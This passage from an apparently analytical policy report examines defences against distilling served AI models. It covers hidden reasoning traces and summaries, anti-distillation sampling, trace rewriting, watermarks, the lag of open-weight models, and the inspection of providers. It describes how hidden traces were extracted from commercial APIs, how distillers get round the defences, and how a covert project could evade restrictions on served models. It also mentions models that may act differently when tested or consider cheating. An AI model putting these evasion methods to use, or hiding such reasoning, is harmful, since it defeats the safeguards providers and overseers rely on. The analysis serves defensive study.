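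The team tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning on the five models small enough for it, and this combination gave the best average. Distilling first added 6 to 7 percentage points for the Llama and Gemma models, but about 1 point or less for the three Qwen models.

The paper's explanation is that the two methods push a student in different directions. If $p_t$ is the teacher's probability for each possible solution $y$ and $p_s$ is the student's, distillation reduces

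$$D(p_t \,\|\, p_s) = \sum_y p_t(y)\,\log\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}$$

Under certain assumptions, reinforcement learning reduces the same quantity with $p_s$ and $p_t$ exchanged, for an ideal teacher that spreads its attempts evenly over correct solutions. Suppose this teacher uses two methods equally often, and the student uses only the first. The formula above gives infinity, because the student never uses the second method. The exchanged version gives only $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. Distillation therefore pushes the student to try everything the teacher might do, including methods it can't yet carry out properly, while reinforcement learning lets it concentrate on whatever works.

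The distilled text only has to get the student model to succeed occasionally, as in the agent experiments described earlier, and a compressed trace may be enough for that.

### Full traces against traces rebuilt from summaries

Javaheri and colleagues then tested whether a summary holds enough information for this. They used a small model to write approximate traces from the teacher's summaries, and trained Llama-3.2-3B on the results. The rebuilt traces could differ from the originals as long as they were about as useful for training. In the first test, the teacher was an open-weight Qwen model with 14 billion weights, so the team could also train a student on the real traces. The training set had about 8,000 questions.

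| What the student trained on | Harder problems, before RL | Harder problems, after RL | School problems, before RL | School problems, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher text | 2.9% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 40.7% |
| Full traces | 13.1% | 21.5% | 33.4% | 48.7% |
| Traces rebuilt from summaries | 10.4% | 21.8% | 24.0% | 36.7% |

"RL" stands for reinforcement learning, and the figures for harder problems are averages of Minerva Math and MATH500. Right after distillation, the summaries seemed to have protected the teacher somewhat, but after reinforcement learning the difference on the harder problems was gone.

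Distillers did less well on school problems, where the student with rebuilt traces ended up 12 points behind the one with full traces and did worse than a student that had no teacher at all. Across all three tests, the gap between full and rebuilt traces narrowed only from 4.9 points to 3.8. Javaheri and colleagues reasonably put more weight on the harder problems, because a real distiller would want skills that its own model lacks.

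A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, on more difficult questions, closed the gap on school problems (49.0% with rebuilt traces, 48.4% with full ones). A gap of about 2 points then opened on the harder problems, in favour of full traces. It may be partly noise. MATH500 has only 500 problems, so a score near 20% has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{500}} \approx 1.8\ \text{points}$$

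but it could also mean that full traces contain something that becomes useful only as the student improves.

Training directly on the summaries raised the student's score at first, but the advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning. Training on text that the small rebuilding model wrote without seeing the summaries didn't help either. The gain therefore came from information in the summaries, but a distiller has to process them before training on them. The paper says this processing takes little compute, especially compared with reinforcement learning.

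### The same test on commercial models

The team repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers. For comparison, it obtained full hidden traces from the first two, but not from Gemini. Students trained on those traces averaged 19.4% on the three tests with Claude as the teacher and 19.9% with GPT-5 mini. Reinforcement learning raised these averages to 29.1% and 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for a student that had only reinforcement learning. Students trained on traces rebuilt from the providers' own summaries performed about as well as those trained on the full traces.

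These results count against summaries as a defence, but they come from a case that was easy for the distiller. At the main setting, the median trace from Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 175 tokens long, shorter than the 400-token summary in the earlier illustration, so the summaries can't have left out much. A summary of an 8,000-token trace has to omit far more, and nobody seems to have tested whether a distiller could rebuild a trace that long equally well.

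The student may also have been too weak to show a difference. Both commercial teachers are much stronger than the Qwen model, yet the student averaged slightly lower after training on their full traces than after training on Qwen's (30.5%). A student that can't benefit from a better teacher may not be harmed by a worse copy of the teacher's reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues say they tested only small models, and only on mathematics. They expect the same weakness in long programming tasks, where an agent produces many intermediate outputs, but haven't shown it.

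They conclude more broadly that a defence probably fails if someone can rebuild approximate traces from its output. They found a similar pattern with text altered to mislead a student model. The conclusion seems right for short, checkable problems. For research-level work it is a plausible guess, since a distiller whose model can't follow a summary also can't fill in the missing steps.

Anthropic reported that extracted reasoning fell by 90 to 99%. If summaries and ordinary answers can replace much of the hidden text, distillers lost less than that figure suggests.

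### Judging batches of requests instead of single answers

A mathematician and a distiller may send the same request for a proof, and leaving steps out of the answer would hurt both of them. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that providers would accept this, because customers would move to a competitor that gave complete answers. They suggest looking at batches of related requests, where the two are easier to tell apart because the mathematician asks for a few proofs connected to her own work, while a distiller asks for thousands on every subject.

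Such a defence would also cover uses that hiding the trace doesn't prevent, such as having the model grade a student model's attempts. But the related requests are hard to find while the campaign is still running, since distillers spread them over many accounts. The paper says existing defences of this kind probably detect attacks only in hindsight. Anthropic's fastest bans come much sooner, within two hours, but a large operation can still collect a lot in that time.

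### Have the hidden traces stayed hidden?

In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they had recovered hidden reasoning from the commercial APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They told the companies before publishing.

The repairs were still incomplete a month later. Google had blocked the method by the time Javaheri and colleagues ran their experiments, so they had no full traces from Gemini. But the method still worked on OpenAI and Anthropic models through at least one cloud service. Anthropic has since tightened the limits on where customers can reuse the encrypted traces of its newest models. Its documentation doesn't present these limits as a response to the August finding, and no one seems to have independently tested whether they are enough.

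Hiding the reasoning trace still makes distillation more work, because a distiller has to rebuild the reasoning or find a new way to extract it. This may put off less capable groups, but rebuilding would add little work for large companies that already run reinforcement learning.

### What users and developers lose

Suppose a small shop owner asks a model whether she can afford a second branch. The model answers yes and gives a table of costs, but its reasoning assumed that every month's sales would match December's because December was the last month in her spreadsheet. She would probably notice this in the full trace. A summary might leave it out, since the separate model that writes it has to drop most of the text, and she couldn't tell what was missing.

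A reasoning trace doesn't fully explain an answer, because a model may be influenced by things it never writes down, but it does give a careful reader more chances to catch a mistake. As a developer, Willison objected to running a complex prompt on o1 without being able to see key details of how the model had evaluated it, which he called "a big step backwards".

The loss is greater with agents. If an agent works for three hours and then changes the wrong configuration file, its developer needs to know which log entry or instruction caused the mistake. The record of its actions shows what it did, but the reason may appear only in the trace. Anthropic's progress notes help somewhat, but they are usually a sentence or two long, and the model can skip them. According to Anthropic, its models write fewer notes in long chains of actions and at higher effort settings, so developers get the fewest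 notes in the sessions that are hardest to debug.

Developers also depend on the provider to keep the summaries working. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the "concise" setting had started returning empty summaries. Someone reproduced the fault on three GPT-5 models and passed the report to OpenAI. The fault was small, but it left developers who relied on that setting with no view of the model's reasoning.

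### What outside researchers lose

Researchers read reasoning traces to learn how a model behaves when it believes someone is testing it, or whether it considered breaking a rule before it gave a harmless answer. With a served model, they have to work from summaries. If a summary doesn't mention cheating, they can't tell whether the model never considered it or the summariser left it out.

Researchers can study open-weight models instead of models whose reasoning is hidden. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's open-weight models provide the raw trace for "analysis and safety research". But these models are less capable than the ones OpenAI serves, and a stronger model may behave differently. A provider could also give researchers full traces under contract, much as Anthropic's sales team once did for customers, but it would have to vet applicants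 carefully to keep distillers out.

Hiding traces also has benefits unrelated to distillation. OpenAI advises developers who use its open-weight models not to show the raw trace to the public, since it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions. Summaries can also keep passwords and access keys from appearing on a user's screen. These are good reasons not to show every trace to everyone by default, but they don't justify refusing one to a developer who asks for it to debug her own agent.

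### The provider can still read everything

Encryption hides the reasoning trace from the customer, but the provider holds the key and can still search the full trace for signs of misuse. Anthropic's servers, for example, decrypt the trace whenever a customer sends it back. With a zero-retention customer, the provider can search the trace only while handling a request.

Hiding reasoning traces makes outsiders more dependent on the provider without weakening the provider's own monitoring. If an agent causes damage, the provider can read its reasoning, while the customer has only a summary and an unreadable file. Regulators and independent evaluators would need a right to see the full text to check the provider's account of what happened.

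### Why this barely affects research uplift

Working code is just as useful to a covert project without the reasoning behind it. A provider can't shorten the code much without breaking it. It could shorten only the accompanying explanation, which an experienced engineer may not need.

Compression has a slightly larger effect on questions of judgement. If a model recommends one training experiment over another, the project's scientists would like to know which alternatives it rejected and why. They can still ask the model for a short explanation in its answer, which providers allow because ordinary customers need it too.

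Hiding the traces would hinder a covert project mainly by making the served model's research skills harder to distil. It might delay distillation by more than the September experiments suggest, because research involves longer reasoning than school mathematics and offers fewer answers that a program can check. In the meantime, the project could still ask the served model directly for help.

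## Can answers be altered so that they help readers but not a model in training?

A provider can also keep its text at full length and change the wording. People read a worked solution for its result and for steps they can follow, and few care whether a sentence begins with "so" or "then", but a student model learns from every token. If a provider could choose wording that reads well but trains a student model badly, its customers would lose nothing. Researchers have developed several ways to produce such anti-distillation output, but in most of their tests the teacher's own answers got worse too.

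### Changing the odds of each token

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher picks its next token, without changing the teacher's weights. A provider can't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small open-weight model, the proxy, as a stand-in for the student.

Ideally, the provider would train the proxy on each candidate token and check whether the proxy got worse at, say, mathematics. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would take 100,000 training steps and tests for every token of the answer. The shortcut is to make one slightly damaged copy of the proxy, with its weights moved in the direction that makes it worse at mathematics. If the damaged copy finds a token more probable than the original proxy does, then training on that token pushes a model towards the damage. For very small changes, this comparison gives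 the same ranking of tokens as the slow method. The score for a candidate token $x$ is

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\,\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\,\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

and the teacher then picks its next token with probability

$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p(x;\,\theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $p(x;\theta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $x$ after the text so far. $\theta_T$ stands for the teacher's weights and $\theta_P$ for the proxy's.
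- $g$ is the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights raises its error on the chosen task fastest, and $\epsilon$ is a very small number.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises.
- $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At zero, the teacher writes as usual.
- $Z$ is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the teacher has written "To get the total, we" and is choosing between three words, with $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The numbers are invented.

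| Next word | Teacher's probability | $\hat\Delta$ | Multiplier $e^{0.1\hat\Delta}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | 70% | −4 | 0.67 | 50% |
| combine | 25% | 2 | 1.22 | 32% |
| guess | 5% | 12 | 3.32 | 18% |

The teacher will probably still add the numbers, but a student now sees "guess" more than three times as often. The exponential can also raise the probability of nonsense. If the teacher gave "piston" a probability of 0.001%, but its score were 100, the multiplier would be about 22,000 and "piston" would end up with a probability of about 19%. Something like this happens in a trace printed in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), where a protected teacher correctly works out how many more cows a farmer needs and writes "Piston" about 300 times along the way.

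Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. They tested both on GSM8K's school word problems and MATH's harder competition problems. They report that a teacher with 70% accuracy produced traces that left the student worse than before distillation. When they raised the temperature instead, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% for the same effect. Libon and colleagues used the same set-up on GSM8K and report that the teacher lost about 20 points at that setting and the student about 40.

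### Training the defence into the teacher

Antidistillation sampling has to run the proxy for every token. In tests by Dao and colleagues, the teacher took 89 seconds instead of 26 to answer a batch of questions, and needed almost twice as much memory. That would be very expensive for a provider with millions of customers.

*DOGe* (2025) adds the defence by retraining only the teacher's output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities. One part of the training keeps correct text likely, while another pushes the probabilities away from those of several proxy students. The provider no longer needs the proxies after training, but has to retrain the layer to change the strength of the defence.

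The logit adapters that Dao and colleagues developed leave the whole teacher as it is and add a small network that corrects its token scores, known as logits:

$$z = \tilde z + \delta\,A(h)$$

Here $\tilde z$ stands for the teacher's original scores, $A(h)$ for the adapter's correction, and $\delta$ for a strength between 0 and 1 that the provider can change at any time. Training aims to keep the corrected probabilities close to the teacher's own and to move them towards those of a slightly damaged proxy. Whenever these aims conflict, the second gets more weight, because otherwise the first would gradually undo the protection. A batch took 31.5 seconds with the adapter.

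Dao and colleagues also tested the two older methods on GSM8K. They used the same teacher and student as Savani and colleagues, so their figures are the best available comparison. All the figures except those for DOGe are averages of three runs.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Teacher's loss (points) | Student's loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.5% | – | – |
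| Antidistillation sampling, medium | 79.1% | 50.8% | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strong | 66.3% | 40.4% | 23.0 | 17.2 |
| Logit adapter, medium | 79.9% | 47.7% | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Logit adapter, strong | 68.2% | 39.2% | 21.1 | 18.3 |
| DOGe, usable versions | 83–87% | 55–57% | 2.5–6.4 | 0.5–2.5 |

Before any distillation, the student scored 43.5%. With the adapter at medium strength, a distiller would therefore still gain about four points, while the provider's customers would get almost twice as many wrong answers (20% instead of 11%). Only the strong settings eliminated the distiller's gain, but they made the teacher fail a third of school word problems, so it would not be worth paying for. Some of the DOGe runs failed badly, leaving the teacher with a score of about 31%.

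The adapter did even worse against a more capable student. In a single run at the strong setting, Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.7% after training on the protected traces, higher than the protected teacher's 65.1%. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the Llama student rose from 26%, about chance, to at least 44% under every defence tested. The MATH results are weak evidence either way, because distillation without any defence raised the student's score only from about 10% to 14%.

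### Editing a finished trace

The provider can also edit the teacher's output once the teacher has finished. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, a second model rewrites each trace to make it worse for training, while trying to keep the answer correct. To find a good rewriting instruction, one model proposed candidates, the researchers measured how much each one reduced proxy students' performance, and the model used those scores to propose better ones.

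With the best instruction, students scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a drop of up to 61 points. The teacher improved by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH. These results can't be fairly compared with those in the table, though they look much better, because the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, was far larger than the teacher and corrected the teacher's mistakes. A provider that wants to protect its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting. The experiment shows that a strong model can disguise a weak model's reasoning without spoiling the answers, but it is still unknown whether a leading model could disguise its own reasoning equally well.

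In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) instead delete a few important sentences, which they reasoned distillers would find harder to spot than changes to every token. When a language model writes, parts of its network called attention heads determine which earlier text it draws on. Some heads repeatedly select the same few sentences, which earlier research named thought anchors. Many of these sentences lay out a plan or express doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake".

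Their method works in four steps:

1. Find the attention heads in the teacher that concentrate on a few sentences.
2. Score each sentence of a trace by how much attention it gets from those heads later on.
3. Sort the sentences by type, protecting the statement of the problem and the final answer.
4. Delete up to a set number, starting with expressions of doubt, then plans, then self-checks.

The students, small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, lost more accuracy with more deletions. The teachers lost none, because the method never changes a final answer. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy stayed at 88.9% throughout, but a judge model's rating of its traces fell from 4.89 to 4.68 with up to five deletions, 3.12 with up to ten and 1.06 with up to thirty. On MATH, the rating fell only from 4.62 to 4.05 with up to ten deletions. GSM8K's school problems have short solutions, so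 ten sentences may be most of the reasoning.

These results don't belong in the table either, because two research groups got very different results from the same defence. In Hartman and colleagues' tests, the teacher scored 26.5% on GSM8K with antidistillation sampling at a strength of 0.11. In Libon and colleagues' tests, the same teacher scored about 70% at almost the same strength (0.107). Part of the difference may be that Libon and colleagues prompted the model for a final answer after it had finished writing, however confused the text had become. A customer who received confused text wouldn't get the benefit of that extra prompt.

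### What a distiller can be expected to try

Most of these tests assume a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Real distillers check and filter what they collect. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies the distiller's resources:

- The query budget is the number of requests the distiller can send.
- The data budget is the number of different questions it has.
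- The interface profile covers what the provider's interface lets a customer send and see. It includes settings such as temperature, whether customers can write the opening words of the model's answer, and whether the provider summarises the reasoning.

Anything the distiller does on its own computers counts as free, since the provider can't prevent it.

They also propose a sensible minimum for the query budget. If a defence makes the teacher wrong more often, honest customers will ask again, so the test should let the distiller ask again just as often. Suppose the protected teacher is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent. A customer then needs on average

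$$\frac{1}{0.7} \approx 1.4$$

attempts for a right answer, and a distiller with 5,231 questions, the number in their experiment, should get about 7,500 requests. A stronger defence causes more errors and so entitles the distiller to more requests.

Antidistillation sampling did badly by this standard. Simply cleaning the collected text, without extra requests, lifted the student above its starting level at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. After the most thorough cleaning, the student lost about as many points as the teacher. With twice as many requests as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings. When customers could also write the opening words of an answer, the student nearly recovered at all settings that kept the teacher above 70%. Anthropic removed that option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek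 still offers it.

The claim that a teacher with 70% accuracy can make distillation worse than useless therefore doesn't hold up. But a distiller who takes no precautions still gets a worse student, and one who takes precautions may need twice as many requests. The extra requests cost money and give the provider more traffic to notice.

Libon and colleagues tested only antidistillation sampling, so the other methods have faced only milder tests by their own developers. In one of these tests, a distiller facing the strong adapter raised its student's score from 34% to 45% by discarding some of the traces, which put the student slightly above its starting level. Trace rewriting did better, as two attempts to get around it made the students worse. Sentence deletion still worked when the distiller asked each question several times. But the developers chose these attacks, and someone determined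 to break the defences might find better ones. Javaheri and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning after distillation can undo this kind of protection.

A defence can also be too strong. If a student model gets worse after training on a provider's text, its developer will see that in the next round of tests and throw the data away. The developer will have wasted time and money but can switch to another teacher model. A defence that removed half of the student's gain from the text might go unnoticed for longer.

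### Watermarks that pass to the student

A provider can instead mark its text so that it can later identify students trained on it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* also uses its rewriting model for this, adding an arbitrary association to 10% of the traces. An invented example would be a passing remark that "marlin = 47". A student that trains on enough of these traces learns the association. The provider can then ask a suspect model about marlins, since a model that wasn't trained on the provider's text is unlikely to answer 47.

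The researchers ran 100 trials for each setting, asking each model 5 or 20 questions per trial. A false alarm means finding the watermark in a model that was not trained on the marked text.

| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 | False alarms with 5 | False alarms with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

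The watermark didn't lower the teacher's score, which was 91% with it and 89% without. Older watermarks performed much worse. One that replaces words with synonyms gave a false alarm in at least 76% of trials, and one that makes the teacher favour certain tokens was never detected in either Llama student.

No false alarms in 100 trials is a good result but weak support for an accusation. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing none would be about 5% ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). The trials also involved only three innocent models. A provider would need to test many unrelated models before it accused anyone, but this testing would be fairly inexpensive.

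The watermark survived three attempts to remove it, all of which also made the students worse at mathematics. In these tests, the distiller used a single teacher and didn't know what the watermark looked like. A large company would mix text from several models with its own data and then do a lot of reinforcement learning, so each association would make up a much smaller share of the training. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the watermark would survive that.

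A positive result also doesn't show how the developer got the text. If every customer receives marked text, some will post it online, and an innocent developer's model could learn the association from web pages. A company like SenseTime, which bought conversations from data vendors, would end up with a marked model even if it had never opened an account. The provider could give each suspicious group of accounts its own association to show which group the text came from, but it would still need other evidence to link those accounts to a company.

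### What proof is worth abroad

A provider that finds its watermark in a Chinese company's model may have little to gain from suing. An American court could rule in its favour, but damages would be difficult to collect from a company with no assets in the United States, and a Chinese court might rule differently. Even in a sympathetic court, proving that the model was trained on the provider's text would not be enough.

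The proof could still be useful outside court. At present, outsiders judging accusations of distillation have to trust the providers' traffic records. They could check a watermark themselves, particularly in an open-weight model that anyone can download. The provider could deposit a sealed description of the association with a third party before the suspect model comes out, to show that it didn't search for an odd answer afterwards and call it a watermark. Such evidence would make denials less believable and give governments a firmer basis for sanctions. It might also influence whether cloud companies and business customers outside China offer or use the model.

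But by the time anyone detected the watermark, the model would already exist, and detection couldn't undo what it had learned. A watermark also can't show how much the model gained, since a few thousand marked traces might leave a clear signature without adding much ability. It would be almost useless against a covert project, because nobody outside the project could query its model.

### Does altered text deceive paying customers?

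Customers who pay for a model's best work could fairly object to getting text that the provider has deliberately made worse in some respect. In tests, antidistillation sampling, DOGe and the adapters all lowered the teacher's accuracy at any setting that gave much protection, contrary to their developers' claim that they can hold accuracy constant and customers lose nothing they care about. At medium strength, antidistillation sampling and the adapters lowered it by about 10 points, and customers would pay the same price for the less accurate answers.

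The reply is stronger for sentence deletion, which can't change a final answer, and for trace rewriting, which improved the answers. But accuracy measures only whether the final answer is right, and customers who read the reasoning want to know whether they can rely on it. Sentence deletion removes the model's expressions of doubt first. In the earlier example of the shop owner, a remark that the model wasn't sure whether every month would be like December might be among the first sentences deleted. The answer would be just as accurate, but she would be less likely to spot the mistake.

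A right answer can also come with bad reasoning. Dao and colleagues checked solutions to 50 school problems by hand, without knowing which defence had produced each one. With the adapter at medium strength, 6 of the 42 correct answers came with reasoning that was wrong or incomplete, or that didn't lead to the answer. With antidistillation sampling, 9 of 40 did. They didn't check an unprotected teacher, which would also have made some of these errors. A judge model rated the readability of antidistillation sampling's text at 65 out of 100 at medium strength, compared with 88 for the adapter and 97 without a defence.

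All of these tests used questions with short answers that a program can check. When a customer asks for an essay, a contract or a piece of software, they need the whole text, so there is no separate final answer to leave intact while the rest is altered. The largest American providers already hide their models' reasoning traces, so they would have to alter the summaries of those traces or the answers themselves. Customers would be more likely to notice such changes, and none of these tests included them.

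A newer method called lossless anti-distillation sampling avoids most of the objection. According to Hartman and colleagues, it makes the random choices behind similar prompts match across accounts. A distiller who spreads similar questions over many accounts then gets similar answers, and so has less variety to train on. If the method works as described, nobody gets a worse answer, because each customer still gets one the model might have given anyway. It can't do much against a distiller who asks a different question every time.

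Watermarks are also easier to justify than spoiled text, provided the planted association is harmless and customers know the provider marks its output. A stray "marlin = 47" in a tax calculation could still confuse someone. A provider could state in its terms that it may mark or alter text, without revealing how, so customers who can't accept this could go elsewhere.

### Do providers use these methods?

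No major provider seems to have said publicly that it alters answers to spoil them for training. Libon and colleagues write that several providers already use defences of this kind, but they count summaries of reasoning, which shorten the text without trying to mislead a model trained on it. Their other example comes from a blogger's account of leaked source code for Claude Code, which says that Anthropic's interface silently adds descriptions of made-up tools to the instructions in Claude Code sessions. A model trained on recordings of those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. This is closer to anti-distillation output than summaries are, but it alters the model's instructions rather than its answers.

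The lack of public statements is only weak evidence that providers don't alter their answers. The methods work best on distillers who don't know about them, and US agencies have advised providers to alter suspects' responses subtly, so a provider that followed the advice would have good reason to keep quiet. The published results are a better reason to doubt that providers do this widely, because a company that competes on a few points of accuracy is unlikely to give up ten points for a defence that distillers can largely undo by cleaning up the text.

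## What do these measures cost, and what would get around all of them?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid every measure described so far except the removal of an ability before release. No provider can refuse the request or keep a record of it, and the user can read the whole reasoning trace. How useful it is to restrict served models therefore depends on how far ahead they are of the best downloadable model.

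In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag behind the frontier at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, its latest overall figure. For hacking skills, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

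These estimates are fairly rough. In Epoch AI's index of general capability, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which spans from just below GPT-5 to just above GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts that may serve them badly. A lag of four to eight months seems a reasonable guess, but nobody seems to have measured it for AI research.

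### What a lag of a few months means for a covert project

If the lag stays at six months, a covert project can always download a model about as good as the best served model of six months earlier. Restricting served models therefore delays this help by six months, however long the project runs, so a ten-year project still gets nearly all of it. The project itself may be delayed by less than six months, because public models do only part of its work.

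The project would need chips to run the model, but it could rent them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host open-weight models from Chinese developers, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The host could keep records and refuse requests, so a project that wanted to avoid this would have to use its own chips.

If governments stopped the release of stronger open-weight models on the day providers began restricting served ones, the best downloadable model would fall another month behind every month. After five years, it would be five and a half years behind. Plan A bans advanced open-weight models, and without a limit like that, its restriction on public models would achieve little.

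The lag could also grow without a ban if open-weight developers depend on distillation. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that's right, protecting served models from distillation also limits what a covert project can download. But this is one anonymous account of one model, and Z.AI released GLM-5.4 the same week, which it claimed matched models about three or four times its size.

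### The case against limiting open release

Users can adapt open-weight models to their own needs, and researchers can study them in ways that no provider allows. Lambert, who builds open models at Ai2, writes in Interconnects that Western academics and small companies would suffer most if they lost Chinese open-weight models. There is no immediate substitute, and building a new model and winning users for it takes at least six months. In the meantime, many researchers would move to closed platforms or other subjects.

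American limits on open release wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* argues that restricting American open-weight models would slow innovation in the US and push Chinese developers towards domestic alternatives. Such limits would also give more power to the few companies that serve the strongest models.

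These are good reasons not to limit open release today, when AI research is legal. They would be weaker under a treaty that banned some of it, because a single published model above the treaty's limit would let people get around the restrictions on every served model. The treaty could base that limit on tests of AI research ability and still let developers publish models that score below it. Developers might also be able to publish stronger models trained on filtered data, since filtering still works after someone downloads the weights, but nobody has shown that it works for AI research.

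### The provider that skips the measures

If one provider skips these measures and its model is as good as the others', people refused elsewhere can get the same help there. That provider also saves the cost of the safeguards and gains the customers the others turned away, so it has a commercial reason to keep skipping them.

However, a lax provider matters only if its model is better than the best open-weight model. A rule for providers could therefore cover a handful of companies and leave out the hundreds that serve weaker models.

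The rule would still be hard to enforce because many customers reach the leading models through other companies. CNAS describes what these intermediaries can see and why they may not act on it.

| Intermediary | What it can see | Why it may not act |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, such as Amazon | Nearly everything about the models it hosts | It promises customers privacy and profits whichever developer leads |
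| Commercial router, such as OpenRouter | Who the customer is, which the provider may not know | It earns more when it passes on more requests |
| Routing software that customers run themselves, such as LiteLLM | Everything | The customer is the only one watching |
| Unauthorised reseller | Sometimes the customer's identity and requests | It makes its money by hiding customers |

One reseller, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses.

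Some small providers would like to stop distillation but don't know how. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop minimum defences for these providers. A House bill from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST and industry write voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill sets no deadline for the standards. Voluntary standards could help a provider that lacks expertise, but they would have no effect on a provider that wants the customers others refuse.

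### Checking another country's providers

Under an international agreement, each country would want to know that the other's providers refuse forbidden requests and monitor usage. Refusals are easier to check than monitoring, because inspectors could open ordinary accounts, send a set of forbidden requests and count how many are answered. But a government that wanted to cheat could have the provider refuse everyone except its own covert project, and these tests wouldn't reveal that.

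To find exempted accounts, inspectors would need evidence about real traffic. They could combine the traffic fingerprints, reruns and automated review that MIRI and others have proposed. They would choose fingerprints at random and have the provider produce the matching requests and answers. A computer that both countries trust would rerun the requests to check that the records are genuine, and approved software would then search the records for banned research.

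Suppose a covert project sends one in every 100,000 of a provider's requests. For a 95% chance of including at least one of them, the inspectors would need a sample of about

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.00001)} \approx 300{,}000$$

requests. At the cost that Anthropic's researchers estimated for summarising conversations, about $49 per 100,000, reading them would cost around $150. Rerunning them would cost more, but the sample would be a tiny part of a large provider's traffic.

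Even then, the software might not recognise the project's requests. The inspectors would also have to trust the equipment that takes the fingerprints, and the provider could serve the project from an undeclared data centre. Zero-retention contracts would have to change too. Nobody seems to have tried the whole procedure on a working provider, so for now each country would depend heavily on whistleblowers and spies.

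### Who pays for the restrictions?

Much of the cost would fall on people who aren't helping a covert project or a large distiller. According to Lambert, most start-ups and research groups have very likely distilled something from Claude, GPT or Gemini. Before the Chinese campaigns, providers rarely enforced their bans on training competing models, and he knew of only one prominent case of a provider restricting a company's accounts.

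With better detection, some academics would need the provider's permission for research they have long done without asking. For example, a doctoral student who studies whether refusals pass from a teacher model to a student model may need 50,000 similar answers, which a detector would correctly flag as output collection. Safety researchers whose findings might embarrass the provider would have particular reason to worry about needing its permission.

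Small companies have to work out what counts as "competing". A company is probably allowed to have a served model label 100,000 customer emails, then train a small model on those labels to sort new ones. If it trains a writing assistant the same way and sells it, it may be breaking its contract. OpenAI offers business customers its own distillation tools, and OpenRouter has an optional setting that uses only models whose developers permit distillation. But neither gives a company the right to train on the outputs of any model it chooses.

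A company can avoid this uncertainty by using an open-weight teacher model, which today often means a Chinese one. Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. If American providers enforced their terms more strictly, more American developers would probably do the same.

Companies that sell to the US government have fewer choices. On October 20, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including tools built on its open code, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). Vendors must also keep DeepSeek out of their own systems. The department cited the risk of sending data to China, not distillation, and the order covers only DeepSeek. Steptoe thinks it could also discourage use of other Chinese open-weight models.

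Ordinary users in China would lose access if the United States shut down the resellers. According to CNAS, the resellers' customers include developers and researchers who want help with programming, translation and drafting. Those users already take a risk, because some resellers send traffic over the networks of state-linked Chinese telecoms companies, which have to cooperate with the security services.

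### Is breaking the terms the only legal wrong?

Sokhansanj, writing for LawAI, argues that distillation isn't theft under existing American law. He considers several possible claims.

| Claim | Does it fit distillation? |
|---|---|
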